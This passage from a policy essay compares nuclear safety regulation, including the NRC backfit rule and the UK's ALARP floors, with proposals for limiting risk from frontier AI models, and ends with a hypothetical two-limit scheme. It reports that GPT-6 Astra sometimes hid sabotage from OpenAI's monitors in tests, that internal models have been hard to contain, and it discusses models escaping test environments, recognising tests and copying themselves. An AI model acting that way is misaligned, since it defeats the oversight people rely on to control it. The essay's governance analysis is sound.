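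Outsiders have also begun to gain more access. In November, more than two months after Astra's release, OpenAI started a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). It is less clear whether OpenAI's own scrutiny has become stronger or weaker. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

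### Licensing without a published standard

The US government has also begun to restrict models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

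A 19-day withdrawal is short by nuclear standards, since British regulators spent about four years assessing Hitachi-GE's reactor. But nuclear applicants can read the rules they must meet, while the American government hasn't published an acceptable level of risk for AI models. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

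An unpublished standard can be too strict for one model and too lax for the next, and outsiders would struggle to detect either mistake. When a model returns to the market, they can't easily check whether it has become safer or officials have decided to accept more risk. Developers also can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen.

### State laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both hold large developers to their own published frameworks, but neither sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally.

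These laws make voluntary promises more binding. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although according to SaferAI's study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. It could also encourage vague promises, because a company that promises to pause at a precise threshold is easier to prosecute than one that promises to take action "as appropriate".

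However, legal requirements have broadened the harms that companies must plan for. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this framework covers single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count under the new framework but fall below the "severe harm" that the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

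Congress might go further. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

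The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three bills appears to set an acceptable probability of harm, so the effect of the MONITOR Act would depend largely on how officials decided which models to approve. They would have the same reasons as drug regulators to lean towards refusal. With a published limit, officials could more easily defend approving a useful model that later did some harm, and developers would have grounds to challenge a refusal.

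### Too strict or too lax

The strongest evidence of excessive caution so far is a series of short delays. OpenAI's pauses lasted about two weeks and 11 days, the government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Some of these delays may have done more harm than good, especially if they kept defenders from finding software flaws. But none resembles the decades in which American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and companies chose several of the delays themselves.

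There is more evidence of laxity. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring a dangerous model, companies have weakened their commitments without clear explanations, and Astra's release rested on a standard that outsiders couldn't check. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies reportedly have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, and others want training to stop.

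The staff could be wrong, and an article based on insiders' accounts can't show how many of their colleagues agree. If the models are safer than the staff fear, holding them back would be too cautious. Outsiders can't determine whether the staff are right without access to the models.

Astra's record also doesn't settle whether releasing it was wise. If the model added one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, far above any limit discussed earlier, there would still be a 99.75% chance that it caused none in its first three months. The harm from the delays is just as uncertain, because nobody has published a count of the flaws defenders would have repaired, or the attacks criminals would have carried out, if Astra had come out a month earlier.

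Delaying a release also leaves some of the danger in place. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A model that escapes during training can do harm before any customer uses it. Government access 30 days before release would come too late to prevent that, and might never come for a model that a company keeps internal.

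## Rules that keep a limit from drifting in either direction

British regulators have made radiation targets stricter without new evidence of danger, and AI companies have weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Even a well-chosen limit can drift unless rules govern how it may change. Most rules against endless tightening require someone to put a price on risk, so they suit routine radiation much better than loss of control over an AI system. Rules against loosening require less measurement, but someone outside the company must have the power to enforce them.

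### Britain's attempt to set a floor

A floor is a level of risk below which nobody has to make further reductions. HSE's "broadly acceptable" line has never fully worked as one, because the legal duty to reduce risk continues below it. ONR converts that line into a dose target for the public, and the duty continues below the target too. If each sievert carries a 5% risk of death, a risk of 1 in a million a year corresponds to 0.02 millisieverts a year, a fifth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

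*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the UK taskforce's final report (Fingleton, 2025), says that companies and inspectors also treat these targets as goals to reach. In 2006 regulators lowered several of them because average doses in the industry had fallen, so operators who had reduced doses in effect faced stricter targets. ONR acknowledges that the reductions in the targets "were not prompted by reviews of risk estimates".

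The taskforce wanted ministers to define tolerable risk, because the definition depends on what society values. Ministers would then direct regulators to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. The taskforce considered a completely fixed cut-off, which it called a "safe harbour", but decided the direction would be enough. It also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test, which would take into account whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity.

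The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle but planned a narrower change to the rules on risk. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, ministers promised that an expert panel would define the terms by June. They kept the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework unchanged, and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law instead of replacing it.

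*Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September, with the risk definitions more than 90 days late. By then, ONR had published a policy explaining that the law doesn't prescribe "relevant good practice", the standard behind its demand for filters on Hitachi-GE's reactor. *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that ONR expected to publish revised safety principles in December. It is too early to tell whether any of these changes will make reactors cheaper.

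Ministers call the 0.02-millisievert target overly conservative because the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. But under the linear model, which they kept, that dose carries a risk of about 1 in 7,700 a year, above HSE's upper limit for the public. The comparison shows that the target is strict, but the average dose is a poor guide to what a company may impose on its neighbours.

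A developer could abuse a floor by splitting a large risk among many AI models that each stay below it, so a regulator would also need to limit the models' total risk.

### Cost caps and the backfit rule

A cap on spending per unit of risk averted, such as the NRC's price for averted radiation dose, ends the duty to reduce risk when further reductions become too expensive. The NRC (1997) used this approach to check a rule that prepares plants for a complete loss of AC power. It found that plants had spent an average of just under $5,000 per person-rem averted, and that each person-rem averted was worth slightly more than $5,000. A few plants that spent far more than the others had raised the average. The rule's benefits roughly matched its cost, although a cap applied to each plant might have excused the most expensive changes.

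A cap works only if its price and its estimate of the benefit are sound. The price can go out of date, as the $1,000 figure for reactor waste systems did. Operators can also exaggerate the cost to avoid a demand, and regulators can exaggerate the danger to justify one.

The backfit rule applies a similar test to new requirements for reactors that already have a permit or licence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting*, the NRC must show in a written analysis that a change would bring a "substantial increase" in overall protection, and that the increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. The NRC can also consider downtime, workers' radiation doses, and whether the change would make the plant more complicated to run.

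A weaker version of the rule from 1970 also required substantial additional protection, but didn't explain how to establish it. *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that NRC staff had been getting around it. During licence reviews, staff asked whether a plant needed some extra safety measure, and utilities usually installed it because waiting for an answer would have cost more. Two utilities spent about $100,000 per plant on instruments for a danger that the NRC later decided wasn't significant. Staff also demanded more testing of emergency diesel generators, which made them less reliable.

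In 1981 the NRC began requiring senior managers to review such changes, but staff continued to bypass the process, partly because they disagreed about what counted as a backfit. The 1985 revision settled the question by counting new staff interpretations of old rules as backfits. The auditors thought the revised system was sound but too new to judge.

In 1987 a federal court struck down the revised rule because it improperly let the NRC consider costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The version issued in 1988 keeps the cost test but exempts changes that a plant needs for "adequate protection" of the public or to comply with existing requirements. The NRC must require changes needed for adequate protection, whatever they cost, and it may redefine "adequate" without a cost test.

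These exceptions are necessary, but they leave a lot of room for relabelling. After Fukushima, the NRC justified three related orders in three different ways. It justified one order for stronger containment vents as necessary for adequate protection, and a later, more demanding one as worth its cost. It required instruments to monitor spent fuel pools under an "administrative exemption", which isn't among the rule's exceptions.

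A backfit rule can also block useful improvements. Ten small changes might together make a plant much safer, but the rule could block each one because none is substantial alone. For AI, such a rule would protect customers from constant changes to models they rely on, but it would also protect old models with weak safeguards. It would suit AI only if regulators could still act quickly when somebody discovered a serious flaw.

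### Deadlines and expiry dates

A decision deadline stops a regulator from refusing something by never deciding. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that Britain aims to shorten reactor design assessments to two years, about half the time Hitachi-GE's took.

Deadlines don't always make an agency act on time. President Trump's May 2025 order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months to finish them. The agency didn't propose removing ALARA until July 2026, more than four months late. It finished its first major reactor rule under the order in October, a month before the final deadline, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026). That rule lets applicants reuse safety data from government test reactors if they explain how their design differs.

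The outcome when a regulator misses a deadline matters more than the deadline's length. If the application is then approved automatically, a developer benefits from submitting a confusing application at a busy time. If it is refused automatically, an overworked regulator can block a safe product without giving a reason. A fairer rule would require a written decision from a named official and allow one short extension for missing evidence.

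An expiry date makes the regulator justify keeping a rule. In December 2025 the NRC attached expiry dates to several of its regulations under another presidential order. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reports that the agency exempted most of its rules because they were outside the order's scope or were needed to protect the public. Many of the rules that received a date were obsolete or duplicated others, so the immediate effect was small. The larger change is to future rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) explains that in specified circumstances they must expire within five years unless the NRC extends them.

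The most important rule to receive an expiry date requires designers to show that a new reactor could survive the impact of a large airliner. The NRC withdrew the date after critical public comments, then restored it in April 2026. The rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it after asking the public about its costs and benefits, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). Opponents of a rule can abuse an expiry date by doing nothing, since an understaffed regulator may let a useful rule lapse.

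### The same standard for rival technologies

Regulators could also apply the same standard to technologies that do the same job. If they counted a death from coal smoke as much as one from radiation, strict nuclear rules would be less likely to push utilities toward coal. The UK taskforce recommended a limited version, with nuclear dose targets that match what Britain accepts in other uses of radiation, such as medicine.

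Equal treatment doesn't necessarily favour nuclear power. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Equal standards are also easy to abuse, because a company can always ask to be regulated as leniently as its most dangerous rival. In AI, the same risk limit could apply to downloadable and online models, but a downloadable model would usually have to be less capable to meet it, because users can remove its safeguards.

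### How to stop a limit from loosening

When a company compares every model with the previous one, each small increase in risk looks harmless, even if the increases add up. A fixed baseline prevents this, and it also keeps a limit from tightening just because operators improve. If British regulators had tied their 2006 targets to estimated harm instead of the industry's average dose, the targets wouldn't have fallen as operators improved. A company could abuse a fixed baseline by choosing a year when risk was already high, so somebody else should choose it.

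Published reasons make a change easier to challenge. When the NRC uses an exception to the backfit rule, it must document its objectives and its grounds for the exception. ONR published its reasons for lowering its dose targets, and 19 years later the taskforce drew some of its best evidence from them. But a company's published reasons, like its limits, can be vague. A useful explanation would state what new evidence had appeared and how much the change would raise or lower the expected risk.

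Developers have a conflict of interest when they set their own limits, yet Caputo and colleagues note that governments have so far mostly left this political choice to them. Public bodies have interests too. The British government, for example, wants more reactors and plans to give ONR a legal objective to further economic growth, climate and national security goals. The body that sets an AI limit should therefore be independent of developers and also have to publish a draft of the limit and the evidence for it.

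Outside reviewers can expose drift that insiders have stopped noticing, as Congress's auditors did at the NRC, but that doesn't guarantee a different decision. Public criticism, for example, delayed the expiry date for the aircraft rule by only a few months. AI developers shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss their reviewers.

Nuclear regulators have usually tightened rules after accidents by making new decisions, such as requiring emergency response centres after Three Mile Island. A limit that tightened automatically after an incident would take effect faster and leave a developer less time to argue for an exception. It would also give the developer a reason to hide incidents, so the penalty for hiding one would have to be much worse than the tighter limit. If the tighter limit never lapsed, each incident would add to the regulatory ratchet.

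### A scheme with two limits

A hypothetical scheme for frontier models shows how these devices could be combined. It covers the chance that a model will help someone cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The baseline is a world without AI models, and a public body writes the rules.

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Upper limit | A model may add at most 100 in a million to the yearly chance of the epidemic |
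| Floor | If it adds less than 1 in a million, the developer needn't reduce the risk further |
| Cost test | Between these levels, the developer must adopt any safeguard that costs up to 3 times its benefit, at $10 million per death averted |
| Safety margin | Assessors multiply the risk estimate by 10 if it rests on expert judgement alone, or by 3 after controlled trials and an outside audit |
| Irreversible harm | Work on the model stops if outside testers can get it to escape its test environment or to commit sabotage without its monitors noticing |

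The assessors apply the margin before comparing a model with the upper limit or the floor. The cost test uses the estimate without the margin, because the factor of 3 already favours safety. Nobody can recall a model once it is available for download, so the margin for an open release stays at 10.

The table below shows the results for three models, with risks in chances per million a year.

| Model | Best estimate | With margin | Result |
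|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service model | 0.05 | 0.5 | Release |
| General model, before trials | 20 | 200 | Not yet |
| General model, after trials | 25 | 75 | Apply the cost test |
| Medical model, public release | 200 | 600 | Refuse |
| Medical model, hospitals only | 10 | 30 | Apply the cost test |

The customer service model stays below the floor even with the widest margin, so its developer doesn't have to pay for trials or add filters.

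The first risk estimate for the general model is well under the limit, but the evidence is too weak to rely on. Trials then raise the estimate from 20 to 25 in a million, yet the model passes because better evidence justifies a smaller margin. This gives the developer a reason to investigate a risk even when the results may be unwelcome.

The developer must consider two safeguards. A filter costing $30 million a year would lower the risk by 13 in a million, averting an expected 1.3 deaths a year. That is worth $13 million, and the developer must spend up to three times that amount, or $39 million, so it has to install the filter. Identity checks costing $100 million a year would lower the risk by another 5 in a million, which justifies spending only $15 million, so the developer can leave them out. But if the true risk were ten times lower, the filter wouldn't be worth requiring, and if it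 were ten times higher, the identity checks would be worth requiring too.

Suppose an attacker then gets past the filter. An automatic rule returns the margin to 10 for six months. The remaining risk of 12 in a million now counts as 120 in a million, which is over the limit. The developer must withdraw the model or pay for identity checks, which bring the figure down to 70. After six months the smaller margin returns unless the assessors publish a reason to keep the larger one.

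Public release of the medical model would help doctors prevent 120 deaths a year but cause an expected 20, a net gain of 100 lives. Supplying only vetted hospitals would prevent 90 and cause 1, a net gain of 89. Refusing public release therefore loses 11 lives a year if the best estimate is right, but restricting access saves more lives if the true risk is more than about 1.6 times the estimate. Protection against such a large error seems to justify that loss, though the loss would grow if many patients lived far from a participating hospital.

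None of this matters if a model fails the rule on irreversible harm. GPT-6 Astra, which in tests sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's monitors, would have failed it. OpenAI would then have had to fix that problem before continuing, however much Astra helped defenders.

### Which views could accept the scheme

Supporters of a numerical limit could accept the scheme most easily, since it fixes the upper limit before anyone tests a model. They might disagree about how strictly to apply it. Koessler and colleagues, for example, would probably use the same numbers to set capability thresholds and leave more room for judgement.

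Supporters of ALARP would recognise the cost test between the two limits, which is biased towards safety. Many would object to the floor, because it would let the developer of the customer service model refuse even a filter that cost almost nothing. The taskforce's exception for "strong and compelling reasons" might satisfy some of them.

Critics of open-ended duties would welcome the floor and the cost test but worry about the margin, because ten is arbitrary and cautious assessors would be tempted to raise it. It could help if the margins expired every two years unless the public body justified them again with evidence of how far earlier estimates had been wrong.

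People who judge a model by its marginal risk couldn't accept the fixed baseline as a rule for one company. If attackers could already download an equally dangerous model, refusing public release of the medical model would prevent no attacks, and people it could have saved would die. Supporters of the marginal-risk view might accept the scheme as a law that applied to every developer, including those that publish downloadable models.

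Supporters of near-zero tolerance would reject the scheme for superintelligence. Passing a test for escape and sabotage doesn't prove that the yearly chance of extinction is below 1 in 100 million, especially if a model can recognise the test. They could accept it for weaker systems alongside a ban on building superintelligence.

### When nobody can price the risk

Several of these rules stop working when risk estimates are too unreliable for a cost-benefit calculation. A developer can't show that a risk is below the floor, and a regulator can't show that a new requirement would bring a substantial gain. Adding a safety margin doesn't help either, because nobody knows whether the right factor is 10 or 10,000.

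Joslin and colleagues suggest handling uncertainty about low doses of radiation by running the cost test under several plausible models of harm instead of only the linear one. This works if experts can list the plausible models and roughly agree on how likely each is to be right. For loss of control, experts disagree mostly about those likelihoods, so the result would depend on whose judgement the regulator used.

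Regulators who must weigh the costs and benefits of reducing a risk they can't quantify tend to ignore the danger or avoid the test. The benefit of the NRC's aircraft rule depends on whether somebody will deliberately crash an airliner into a reactor, and there is no failure rate for that. The NRC put an expiry date on the rule partly because it had never quantified the benefits, and when it reconsidered the rule, it concluded that the costs weren't justified. The NRC also had only a qualitative case for requiring instruments in spent fuel pools, so it exempted that order from the usual test.

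Rules that don't need a price are more reliable here. An outside body can still set fixed requirements, such as keeping a model off the internet during training, and incidents can trigger tighter rules. For dangers that nobody can quantify, Caputo and colleagues propose writing disaster scenarios in advance and moving a system to a higher tier when part of one occurs. For example, if a model copied itself to another computer inside the company, the developer would have to add safeguards even if the model had harmed nobody.
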